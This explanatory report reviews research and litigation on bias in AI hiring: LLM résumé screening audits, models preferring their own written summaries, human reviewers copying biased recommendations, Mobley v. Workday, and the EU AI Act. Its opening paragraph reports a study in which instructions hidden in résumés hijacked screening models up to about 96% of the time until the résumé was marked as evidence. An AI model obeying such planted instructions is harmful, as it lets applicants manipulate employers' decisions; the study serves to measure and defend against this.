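Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found little or no racial bias in four models, and little or no caste bias when they used Indian surnames. They tested 210 résumés across 14 jobs and asked for judgements in six ways, including yes or no, a numerical score and a comparison of two candidates. Scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than yes-or-no answers did, while the outcome of a comparison often depended on which résumé came first. The researchers also hid instructions to the screener inside résumés. Without protection, the models followed these instructions up to about 96% of the time. Clearly marking the résumé as evidence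 and stating in the prompt who could change the rules reduced this to below 6%. An employer renting a closed model can use this system-level fix, although it addresses manipulation and not bias.

Equal selection rates are also of limited value if the model can't identify good candidates. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all the other's qualifications plus some further relevant ones. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 96% of cases, and larger, newer models generally did better than smaller ones. But many models fell short of 95%, even though the right answer was clear. When two candidates were equally qualified, the models often picked one even though they could have chosen neither. In software engineering and some other occupations, certain models picked Black and female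 candidates more often.

### When applicants and employers use the same model

All these audits look for differences between social groups. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, studied a bias that depends on which tool the applicant used to write the résumé. They used 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models became common. Several models each wrote a new opening summary from the rest of the résumé, within a set length range. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one, presented in random order, and chose the stronger.

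Xu and colleagues measure self-preference as the probability that a model picks its own text minus the probability that it picks the alternative. A score of 82% means that it picks its own text 91% of the time and the other 9%. After they adjusted statistically for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, the larger models scored between 67% and 82%, with GPT-4o the highest. Such features are an imperfect measure of quality, so they also had 18 people judge a sample of pairs. The three models in this check consistently chose their own summaries, even when the judges had preferred the human-written ones.

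A simulation of shortlisting in 24 occupations estimated how much candidates gain when the model that screens their résumés also wrote the summaries. Each pool contained five candidates' résumés, each in two versions, one with a human-written summary and one with a summary by the screening model. The model chose four of the ten versions for interview. Averaged over three screening models, the versions with the model's own summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be chosen, depending on the occupation. If the 60% compares selection rates, those versions filled about 2.5 of the four places on average, instead of the two expected without any preference. The advantage was largest in business occupations such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture.

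This harm occurs only when some applicants use the same model as the employer. GPT-4o's preference for its own prose would have no effect if all the applicants wrote their own summaries or if a person read the applications. Applicants who write their own summaries lose out, and they have no way of knowing which model the employer uses. A matched-pair test that varies the applicant's name would miss the problem because both versions would have the same author. Testing the applicants' writing tool by itself would also miss it.

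It is less certain how closely the applicant's model must match the employer's. The simulated pools had no summaries by other models, so some of the advantage may apply to AI writing in general. When models compared their own summaries with those of another model, the results were mixed. After adjustment for quality, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own text by 12% over GPT-4o's and by 15.5% over that of Meta's LLaMA 3.3-70B. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, and LLaMA showed little preference either way. Whether an applicant uses a model at all may therefore matter more than whether it is the employer's model.

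Xu and colleagues tried two fixes that an employer could make without access to a model's internals. In one, they instructed the models to judge only the content and ignore whether a person or an AI had written it. This reduced LLaMA's self-preference from 79% to 30%, but GPT-4o's only from 82% to 61% and DeepSeek-V3's from 72% to 60%. In the other, they added two small LLaMA models and took a majority vote, which brought all three scores down to between 23% and 30%. The vote may lead to worse hiring choices, which the bias score doesn't measure, because the two small models can outvote the large one. Castleman and colleagues found that smaller models are generally worse at recognising the better candidate.

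An employer could also remove the summary before the model screens the résumé. The two versions in this experiment differed only in their summaries, so this would have made them identical. But real applicants may also use a model to write the other sections.

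## People who review biased AI recommendations

Employers who use screening models often say that a person makes the final choice. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies said they rejected applicants without human review. EU law also requires human oversight of some AI systems. Reviewers are expected to notice unfair recommendations and overrule them.

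The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog for its own institutions, lists four conditions for effective review in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (EDPS, 2025), taken from work by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to override the system, enough information to judge its output, the authority to disagree with it, and the intention to protect the people affected. Polish job centres fell well short of these conditions between 2014 and 2019. An algorithm sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could in theory change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes.

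Even a well-placed reviewer may follow an AI recommendation when their own judgement would have been better. Researchers call this over-reliance. The EDPS describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, regardless of their experience. Bias in hiring is probably harder to catch than a misread scan, because a reviewer sees only one version of each applicant. A reviewer could not have noticed, for example, that Claude treated Tamika Williams and Todd Baker differently.

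### An experiment with 528 reviewers

Wilson and colleagues tested whether people correct a racially biased screening system. Their 528 participants completed 1,526 usable scenarios covering 16 occupations. The researchers call the eight well-paid occupations, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst, high-status, and the eight poorly paid ones, such as housekeeper and usher, low-status.

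In each scenario, a participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were men from one other group (Black, Hispanic or Asian), all with similar qualifications. Names and memberships, such as "Asian Student Union", signalled race. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, included to check attention and disguise the study's purpose. An attentive participant therefore had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. Someone with no racial preference would choose both White men about half the time.

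A green tick or red cross beside each résumé showed whether an AI supposedly recommended an interview. The researchers chose these marks themselves and used six conditions. One condition had no recommendations, and a neutral one recommended one White candidate and one from the other group. Two conditions were severely biased, one toward each group, and recommended both candidates from the favored group and neither from the other. Two more were moderately biased, one toward each group. Every participant began without recommendations and then saw a neutral, a moderate and a severe set in random order.

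To make the moderate bias realistic, the researchers ran the three embedding models from Wilson and Caliskan's 2024 audit on 16,384 versions of the experiment's résumés. They took the 10% most similar to each job description and calculated what share belonged to White candidates. For high-status jobs, the share was 83.5% when the other candidates were Black, 76.5% when they were Asian and 61% when they were Hispanic. The simulated AI favoured White candidates at these rates in one moderate condition and the other group at the same rates in the opposite condition.

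Wilson and colleagues label the biased conditions by whether they fit a stereotype that links White people with high-status jobs. These labels are confusing for low-status jobs because the real models favoured White candidates there too, so the table sorts the conditions by which group the AI favoured. It shows the estimated percentage of scenarios in which White candidates were in the majority, averaged over the three racial comparisons.

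| Recommendations | High-status jobs, AI | High-status jobs, participants | Low-status jobs, AI | Low-status jobs, participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3 | – | 41.4 |
| Neutral | 50.0 | 48.8 | 50.0 | 53.7 |
| Moderate, favouring White candidates | 73.7 | 75.0 | 76.5 | 70.4 |
| Severe, favouring White candidates | 100 | 90.4 | 100 | 84.8 |
| Moderate, favouring the other group | 26.3 | 25.0 | 23.5 | 22.7 |
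| Severe, favouring the other group | 0 | 9.3 | 0 | 13.8 |

With moderate bias, the participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. With severe bias, their choices were slightly less biased than the AI's, but for high-status jobs they still gave the favoured group a majority about 90% of the time, whichever group the AI favoured. This doesn't mean that they accepted 90% of individual recommendations.

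Participants showed no significant racial preference when they chose without AI or with neutral AI. The evidence for this lack of preference is weaker in low-status jobs, where majority-White selections rose from 41.4% without AI to 53.7% with neutral AI. The study could not distinguish that 12-point difference from chance, so it could also have missed a modest bias that participants already had.

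### Personal traits and opinions of the AI

Some participants took an Implicit Association Test about race and status before they screened résumés, and the others took it afterwards. Those who took it first made less stereotypical choices. In high-status jobs, their preference for Black candidates was 13.0% higher and for Hispanic candidates 12.7% higher. In low-status jobs, their preference for Asian candidates was 12.6% lower.

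The 13% figure has been repeated more widely than the statistics justify. Task order had a significant effect that depended on job status, but no individual comparison was significant, so the figure describes a trend. It also averages over every condition, including the one without AI. It measures a rise in choosing candidates who break a stereotype, and in half of the severe conditions the AI favoured those candidates. Norton (2026), in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, misreports it as a rise in choosing candidates the AI was biased against.

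Participants' choices were not predicted any better by their scores on the association test, their stated beliefs about racial groups, their hiring experience, or how much they had heard about AI in recruitment. But participants who thought the recommendations were good or important tended to make more biased choices.

Even participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor were 44.6% less likely to choose mostly White candidates for high-status jobs when the AI was severely biased towards the other group. Those who called the recommendations unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average when severe bias matched the stereotype, but by 49.3% when it contradicted the stereotype. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people recognise familiar prejudices more easily than unfamiliar ones. However, participants gave these opinions after the screening, so some may have judged the AI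 by how often they had agreed with it.

### How far the result applies

The participants were American residents whom the researchers found through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, although they are called recruiters in Norton's headline. Asked about their experience hiring or managing staff, 39.2% said they had a small amount, which was the most common answer. They earned $8.65 however well they chose, whereas a recruiter who keeps sending weak candidates may lose clients.

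The equal qualifications matter more, because they left participants with little besides the ticks to guide them. Someone who must drop one of four similar candidates could reasonably use a recommendation as a tie-breaker. This weakens the argument in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) that such influence seriously threatens people's ability to decide for themselves. But it does little to restore confidence in human review, because real applicant pools contain many nearly equal candidates, and an employer that breaks most ties in favour of one group will end up discriminating.

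The result has several other limits. ChatGPT-4o wrote the work histories. The researchers had people rate them and kept the most evenly matched, but each had only about five ratings. All the candidates were men, so the experiment can't show whether reviewers would correct a bias against women. The four-minute limit allowed about a minute for each qualified candidate. The researchers chose it to match real screening, but a reviewer with more time might look more closely. They also discarded 345 of the original 2,300 scenarios because the participant had picked the unqualified candidate, and another 429 because of an error in the first wave's recommendations.

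### Reviewers who resisted the AI

Professionals followed AI advice much less closely in an experiment reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers, mostly at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

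Some participants decided without AI. Others saw grades from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, or from a "fair" AI that ignored both traits. Both were small statistical models, not language models. The researchers told participants which kind they had, but participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. They followed neither closely. When one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either system.

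The generic AI still influenced participants. Those without AI favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men, and it also led them to discriminate against Italians. People can therefore ignore much of an AI's useful advice and still absorb some of its bias. Participants' own preferences affected their choices about equally with or without AI. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and would put its interests before their own view of fairness.

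The best evidence that reviewers can reduce bias comes from real recruitment. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, software suggested 100 people from a database of CVs. Recruiters could examine the list and then search for more candidates, or skip it and do their own search.

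Kaya and Bogers calculated an impact ratio for women relative to men. The ratio would have been 0.70 if Jobindex had simply contacted the software's top suggestions. It was 0.79 among the suggested people whom recruiters contacted. It rose to 0.85 when recruiters added candidates from their own searches, compared with 0.81 when they did not use the software's suggestions.

Recruiters chose which vacancies to handle with the list, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.85 may reflect the kinds of jobs involved. The ratio also compares everyone in the database, qualified or not, so a month with many vacancies for electricians could lower it without any unfairness. The improvement over the software's suggestions is firmer evidence, because a similar improvement appears when the comparison covers only vacancies where recruiters used the list. But these recruiters worked under unusually good conditions.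 Jobindex hid names, photos and gender from them, and they could look beyond the AI's suggestions. Participants in the American experiment saw racial cues on every résumé and had to choose from five people.

### When reviewers copy a fair model

If people tend to copy a model, making it less biased should also make their decisions less biased. In the University of Washington's announcement of the study, Wilson calls this the "bright side" of her results. But participants in her experiment already chose about evenly without AI, so the neutral recommendations had little bias to correct. The experiment provides valuable evidence that a fair system need not introduce bias, but it does not show that such a system can improve on human judgement.

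The European experiment is a better test, because its participants did have biases. Those who saw the fair AI's recommendations no longer favoured one gender, but they still favoured Germans over Italians. A model-level fix, such as Karvonen and Marks' edit to a model's activations, could therefore help applicants even when people review the model's recommendations, though it might not fully remove the reviewers' own prejudices. Employers still can't rely on those reviewers to correct a biased model's recommendations.

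The choice of model also affects how much bias passes to the person using it, in ways that are hard to predict. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022), people on a crowdsourcing site tried to pick the four members of a given occupation from eight short biographies. Without help, they identified female paralegals 9 percentage points more often than male ones. With advice from a neural network, the gap shrank to 3 points and was no longer significant. With advice from a simpler model that counted words, it grew to 15 points. The simpler model also led them to identify male surgeons 16 points more often than female ones, a significant gap that did not exist when they worked without help.

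People accepted the word-counting model's mistakes more readily, at least 70% of the time in every occupation, even though the screen looked the same whichever model supplied the advice. Peng and colleagues suspect this was because the word-counting model's reasoning was easier to follow. They describe the neural network as unbiased, but their figures show significant gender gaps in its choices for three of the six occupations, including an 11-point gap for paralegals. An employer would therefore need to test the model together with the people who review its recommendations.

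### Changes to the review step

One promising change is to reword the AI's advice. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line. Each summary described a man in distress, whose race and religion varied at random, and participants decided whether to send medical help or the police. Without AI advice, neither the man's race nor his religion significantly affected their decisions.

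When a biased model told participants that they "should call for police help", clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for Black men as for White men. If clinicians called the police for 30% of White men, they would call them for about 40% of Black men in the same circumstances. Clinical training made little difference, as the ratio for non-clinicians was 1.55. But when the same model only flagged a call for "risk of violence", neither clinicians nor non-clinicians showed a significant racial or religious bias.

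The estimates are imprecise, and for race the plausible ranges under the two wordings overlap. The clearest difference was among non-clinicians judging Muslim men. Flags also had less influence when the model was unbiased. Clinicians still responded to them somewhat, but other participants did not respond significantly. An employer that replaced "should be interviewed" with "has five years' experience" might reduce the influence of both the model's bias and its useful advice.

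Another option is to make reviewers record their own choice before they see the AI's. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports in a review of earlier research that such measures reduce over-reliance more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. But three versions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among those who disliked effortful thinking. The idea is plausible for résumés, since Wilson and colleagues' participants chose about evenly before they saw any recommendations. Recording both choices would also let an employer measure how much the AI changed reviewers' choices.

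Explanations are a weaker safeguard. *AI Watchdog* notes that across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation.

The Danish results suggest giving recruiters time and letting them search beyond the AI's list, although no one has tested those changes separately. The professionals in the European study wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions turned out well. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend both, along with regular checks of the combined decisions for bias, which can reveal patterns that no reviewer could see in a single shortlist.

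## Mobley v. Workday and the duties of vendors and employers

Workday, a California software company, hosts the job application pages of many large employers and sells AI tools that help sort the applications. In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued the company for discrimination. He is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, and he has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and been rejected every time.

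Mobley has not proved his claims, and no court has decided whether the tools discriminate. The tools mainly match or retrieve applications rather than generate text. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes three of them from the company's court filings. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters to consider. But an employer that screens résumés with a chat model depends on its supplier in much the same way, so the case bears on generative systems too.

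### From dismissal to a nationwide age claim

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because it did not adequately support treating Workday as an employment agency or as an agent of the employers. She allowed him to revise it, and the new version gave more detail. Mobley said he had applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 one morning and received a rejection at 1:50. He also said Hewlett Packard had rejected him for a job whose requirements matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

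In July 2024, Lin let the main claims proceed. The federal laws against job discrimination apply to employers and to "any agent" of an employer. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) held that a vendor can be such an agent if employers hand over to it a traditional function like rejecting applicants, whether the vendor uses people or software to do the work. By contrast, Lin wrote, a spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent if an employer used the spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and remove everyone over 40, because the product takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly did take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

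The surviving claims are for disparate impact, which means that a seemingly neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group. Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims because a company can know about an effect without intending it.

Lin accepted Mobley's unbroken run of rejections as plausible support for his case, because Workday was the "common denominator" among the employers. At that stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true. Taken alone, the rejections are weak evidence of bias. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, have since said that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). If every application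 had the same independent chance, about 1 in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would receive no offer. That is unlikely for any one person, but it would happen to nearly 400 in a million. Real applications also aren't independent. A résumé that is weak for some ordinary reason is weak in every application, which makes long runs of rejections more likely.

In May 2025, Lin allowed the age claim to go ahead as a nationwide "collective", which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) believes this was the country's first such decision about AI in hiring. Four more plaintiffs had joined Mobley by then. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, they alleged that they had each applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and that employers had almost always rejected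 them without an interview.

Workday objected that its tools might affect applicants differently at different employers, for example if a tool learned from each employer's workforce. The law firm Proskauer reports that Lin rejected this argument because the applicants' common injury was losing the chance to compete on equal terms. The decision was preliminary, and Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard Mobley had to meet as a "low bar". In July 2025, Lin extended the collective to people screened by HiredScore, a set of AI tools from a company Workday had bought the year before. Workday argued that HiredScore was a separate product with different algorithms, and Lin left that question for later.

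### The 2026 rulings and Workday's defence

HR Dive reports that in January 2026 Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law protects existing employees, but not job applicants, from disparate impact, as two appeals courts elsewhere had held. Lin had taken the opposite view in a footnote to her 2024 order, and the age claim is still pending. On 6 March she issued another order on parts of the complaint. Bussing read it after press accounts puzzled her, and concluded in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that it had changed very little.

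On 22 June 2026, Judge Lin rejected Workday's argument that California's discrimination laws did not cover applicants who lived and sought jobs outside the state. Her reason was that Workday had allegedly taken part in unlawful conduct from its California headquarters, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She also kept a claim that the software can screen out disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in their employment history. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, but the claims about Black applicants, women and people over 40 continue.

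In September, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action, which would cover people who had not signed up. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked her to dissolve the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, four years after Mobley sued.

Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. In its filings, as Bot Mutiny summarises them, Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, that each one decides whether to switch on the AI tools and how to configure them, and that each employer's recruiters and managers then choose whom to reject. Workday argues that there is no single practice for a court to judge, because two companies built the three tools and trained them on different data. It also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored the overwhelming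 majority of the people in the collective.

Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that, according to court filings, about 1.1 billion applications were rejected using Workday's software. This figure doesn't show how many applications the AI affected, because employers can take applications through Workday with the AI tools switched off.

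Workday makes a weaker argument from the plaintiffs' own statements, which describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed tool and at nearly 500 that had not. But people who join a lawsuit about rejection have mostly been rejected, so their experiences would look alike with or without a biased tool. A useful comparison would include all applicants and check whether older ones did worse relative to younger ones where the tool was on.

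Workday also says that its technology uses only job qualifications, not traits such as race or age, and that it tests its products for harm to protected groups. The first point does not rebut a disparate-impact claim, because a tool that doesn't use age can still give lower scores to applicants who graduated long ago or took a career break. The tests could rebut the claim if they showed no disparate impact under settings similar to those employers use.

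### What each party can see

Workday knows how its tools produce a score, but it may not know what happened to the people they scored. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, reports that the court refused to make Workday hand over applicant data from the employers that use its tools. The employers own the data and keep it in password-protected accounts that Workday is not free to open. Workday now points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. The expert did not do so because the data the plaintiffs obtained contained no ages. There are good reasons to keep applicants' details in separate accounts, but doing so makes it hard to compare outcomes by age across employers.

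An employer knows which tools it switched on, what it asked for in the job posting and whom it interviewed. Candidate Skills Match rates each applicant as strong, good, fair or low, so the employer can count how many applicants over 40 received each rating if it knows their ages. The employer usually can't inspect the training data, and it has no record of how the same applicants fared with other employers.

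Only the applicant experiences all the rejections. But applicants often don't know which employers used AI, and Claims Journal gives this as one reason for the small number of lawsuits. They also can't see how anyone else was rated.

A shared hiring tool can repeat one mistake across many employers. Suppose five employers are filling similar jobs, and each wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject a qualified person who applies to each is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. If all five use the same tool with the same settings, it rejects the same people, and the chance rises to 2,000 in 10,000. Each employer's error rate is 20% in both cases, so no employer could detect the difference in its own records.

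Suppose five employers use the same screening tool, which wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants over 40 and 20% of younger ones. Among qualified applicants, each employer has an impact ratio of 0.70 / 0.80, or about 0.88, which is above the four-fifths threshold. Yet all five employers reject the same 30% of qualified older applicants. If the error rates were the same but each employer's errors were independent, only about 0.24% of these applicants would be rejected by all five.

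*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* calls this kind of repetition "algorithmic homogenization" and warns that one flawed model could disadvantage the same person in employment, education and housing. Real employers will fall between the two extremes, because they set different requirements and have different people reviewing the results. Recruiters who share a prejudice can also reject the same person repeatedly. In Mobley's case, Workday's figures suggest that only about a fifth of the employers in the plaintiffs' statements had switched on a disputed tool. If that is right, the tools cannot explain the rejections at the other employers.

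### A proposal for disclosure and testing

To address fairness, the same work specifies what providers and deployers of general-purpose models should find out and whom they should tell. It deliberately prescribes no fair outcome, such as selection rates within 80% of each other, because the right outcome depends on how the model is used. Even removing racist language can do harm, because a model that cannot produce it might be useless for finding old clauses in property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning a home.

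Providers should deal with flagrant problems, such as training data in which every depiction of a group is offensive, but researchers don't yet understand well how bias in a general model carries over into the products companies build on it. The proposal asks providers to investigate which biases survive further training, what kinds of further training reduce them, and whether safeguards withstand deliberate attacks. A provider that can't afford this research should release enough information for outsiders to do it.

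Providers should also disclose which companies use their models and in which fields. When a product discriminates, the cause may be the model, a change the deployer made to it, or a use it was never suited to. Without a record of who supplied what to whom, the provider and the deployer can each blame the other and leave the fault uncorrected.

Under the proposal, deployers should disclose which social groups their users belong to, how much of people's personal histories the system stores and uses, what they use the model for, and any modifications they have made to it. Data about group membership could go only to auditors and government agencies, since publishing it can endanger people such as non-citizens. Deployers should also test their systems before and after release, with real and artificial data, and let outsiders test them. An employer could run a new screening tool on last year's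 applications, compare two versions of it on current ones, and give rejected applicants a way to report suspected errors.

Records like these would settle some of the disputes in Mobley's case. A dated list of the employers that had switched on each tool would help identify the people it had scored. An auditor who had applicants' ages could compare ratings by age across hundreds of employers without giving Workday access to anyone's file. But information alone doesn't compensate anyone or stop a harmful practice, and according to the proposal, transparency doesn't guarantee accountability, particularly where people have no means of redress.

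It does not prescribe outcomes, which also suits a general-purpose model better than a hiring tool. An employer choosing whom to interview knows what it is deciding, about whom and under which law, so a regulator could reasonably require it to report its impact ratios and explain any below 0.8.

Even if every company tests its own part carefully, the parts can combine to cause harm, which is a reason to assess risk across the whole system. Such an assessment starts with a harm, such as qualified people in their fifties getting no interviews, and works back through everything that could contribute to it. In hiring, that includes the wording of the job posting, the tool's training, the rating below which recruiters stop reading, the time they have for each application, and the number of employers using the same tool. The most effective remedy may lie outside the model. For example, if recruiters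 never open applications rated "low", they could start reading a random sample of them each month to find qualified applicants the tool has rated too low.

No company has all the information needed to detect harm that vendors and employers jointly cause, and companies have little incentive to look for it. Outside auditors or regulators would need access to both the vendor's tool and the employers' records. A court can order parties to disclose evidence, but in Mobley's case the process has been slow and the evidence is still incomplete.

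### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

American courts are working out the duties of vendors and employers by interpreting the word "agent" in laws from the 1960s to the 1990s, whereas the EU's AI Act sets these duties in advance. The Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. A company like Workday would be the provider of such a system, and an employer using it would be the deployer.

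The Act requires the provider to manage the system's risks, examine its training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it performs and inform applicants that it is in use. The provider must also keep monitoring the system after selling it, partly with data that deployers may supply. This monitoring could combine some of the information that Workday and its customers hold separately. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* notes that a deployer that significantly modifies a system may also take on a provider's duties.

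The proposal's definitions largely match the Act's, but they can differ when a vendor builds a hiring product on another company's general-purpose model. Under the proposal, the vendor would be a deployer because it integrates the model into an application. Under the Act, the vendor is the provider of a high-risk system and the employer is the deployer. The Act's definitions fit hiring better because the vendor knows its product will be used to assess job applicants, while the model's developer may not.

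Early drafts of the Act would have required training data for high-risk systems to be complete and free of errors. The final text requires this only "to the best extent possible". The proposal describes the change as a welcome recognition that nobody can remove all social bias from a general-purpose model's data. It also criticises the Act for defining high risk mainly in terms of health and safety. That criticism applies less to hiring, which the Act explicitly lists as high-risk.

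The EU AI Act's duties take effect in stages. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had duties that include giving technical information to companies that build on those models. The Act's 2024 text set August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties for hiring tools. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these to December 2027 at the latest, so employers cannot count on the original date.

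### Foresight and blame

Workday sells tools for a single purpose, so it can foresee how customers will use them more easily than a company like OpenAI, whose customers use the same model for thousands of purposes. But even a general-purpose provider can do more than improve the model itself. After release, it can ask business customers what they are building, test the most common sensitive uses, and warn customers about conditions that widen the gaps between groups. The provider still can't vouch for each employer's job requirements and cut-offs, so the employer has to test those.

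Another objection is that sharing responsibility among everyone involved will leave nobody answerable. In 2024, Lin asked Workday's lawyers to consider an extreme case in which a vendor knowingly sold a tool that rejected everyone from historically Black colleges, without telling the employers. The lawyers accepted that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless it knew about this. If the law did not reach the vendor either, Lin wrote, "it appears that no party would be liable". Treating the vendor as the employers' agent allows courts to hold it liable.

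Vendor liability doesn't release employers. Sellers quotes a lawyer's view that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against job discrimination, will hold an employer liable for its vendors' mistakes. The two companies can divide the cost by contract, but a rejected applicant should not have to work out which of them was at fault before suing either one. A small employer might have to pay for a defect it had no means of detecting, which is a good reason to require vendors to give customers their test results.

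An employer should still be responsible when a person makes the final decision. Experiments have found that reviewers often follow biased recommendations, so the employer should be able to show how often its recruiters depart from the software's ratings and for which applicants.

In some cases, it will still be difficult to separate the vendor's responsibility from the employer's. According to Strydom, the court has said that Workday's liability as an agent covers what its own AI does but not criteria that an employer chose. Suppose an employer asks for experience with software that came out two years ago, and the vendor's matching tool gives that skill more weight than 20 years of related work. If older applicants then receive lower ratings, a court could separate the effect of the employer's requirement from the effect of the tool's weighting only by rerunning the same applications with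 the requirement removed and then with the weight changed. That would require both the employer's records and the vendor's tool.

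## AI writing suggestions in India and the United States

A writing assistant that offers to finish sentences could harm a group by making its members' writing less distinctive or by helping them less than it helps others. This could happen even though users can ignore every suggestion and the assistant, unlike hiring software, cannot deny anyone a job.

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested for both effects. They used the website Prolific to recruit 60 people who had always lived in India and 58 who had always lived in the United States. Each participant wrote four texts in English, of at least 50 words each. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. While they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans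 saw suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could accept by pressing Tab. The other 24 Indians and 29 Americans wrote without AI.

The researchers told GPT-4o the topic but not the writer's country. The first food it suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. In an earlier trial, GPT-4o offered Indian suggestions once the text included Indian context.

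### Time saved and extra work

The table shows averages per task.

| Measure | Indians without AI | Indians with AI | Americans without AI | Americans with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken (seconds) | 278.4 | 179.6 | 232.0 | 161.1 |
| Suggestions accepted | – | 25% | – | 19% |
| Share of final text from AI | – | 53% | – | 42% |
| Tasks with an accepted suggestion later changed | – | 63.5% | – | 59.4% |

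Suggestions cut writing time by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Americans benefited more, because their writing speed per accepted suggestion was higher, at least in texts with seven or fewer accepted suggestions.

That measure is flawed because it divides a person's total writing speed, rather than the increase due to AI, by the number of suggestions they accept. Suppose two people both write 0.4 words a second, but one accepts four suggestions and the other accepts five. They score 0.1 and 0.08, even though the tool may have helped them equally. Indians accepted more suggestions, so they would tend to score lower however well the suggestions suited them.

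Poorly fitting suggestions can still create work. A person has to read them, type past them or correct them, while someone whose favourite food is pizza can accept the first one. When Indian participants wrote about a public figure, GPT-4o's first suggestions never matched the person they finally named, and all but one were Western. The researchers checked this only for Indians, though, and a first guess at anyone's favourite celebrity will usually be wrong.

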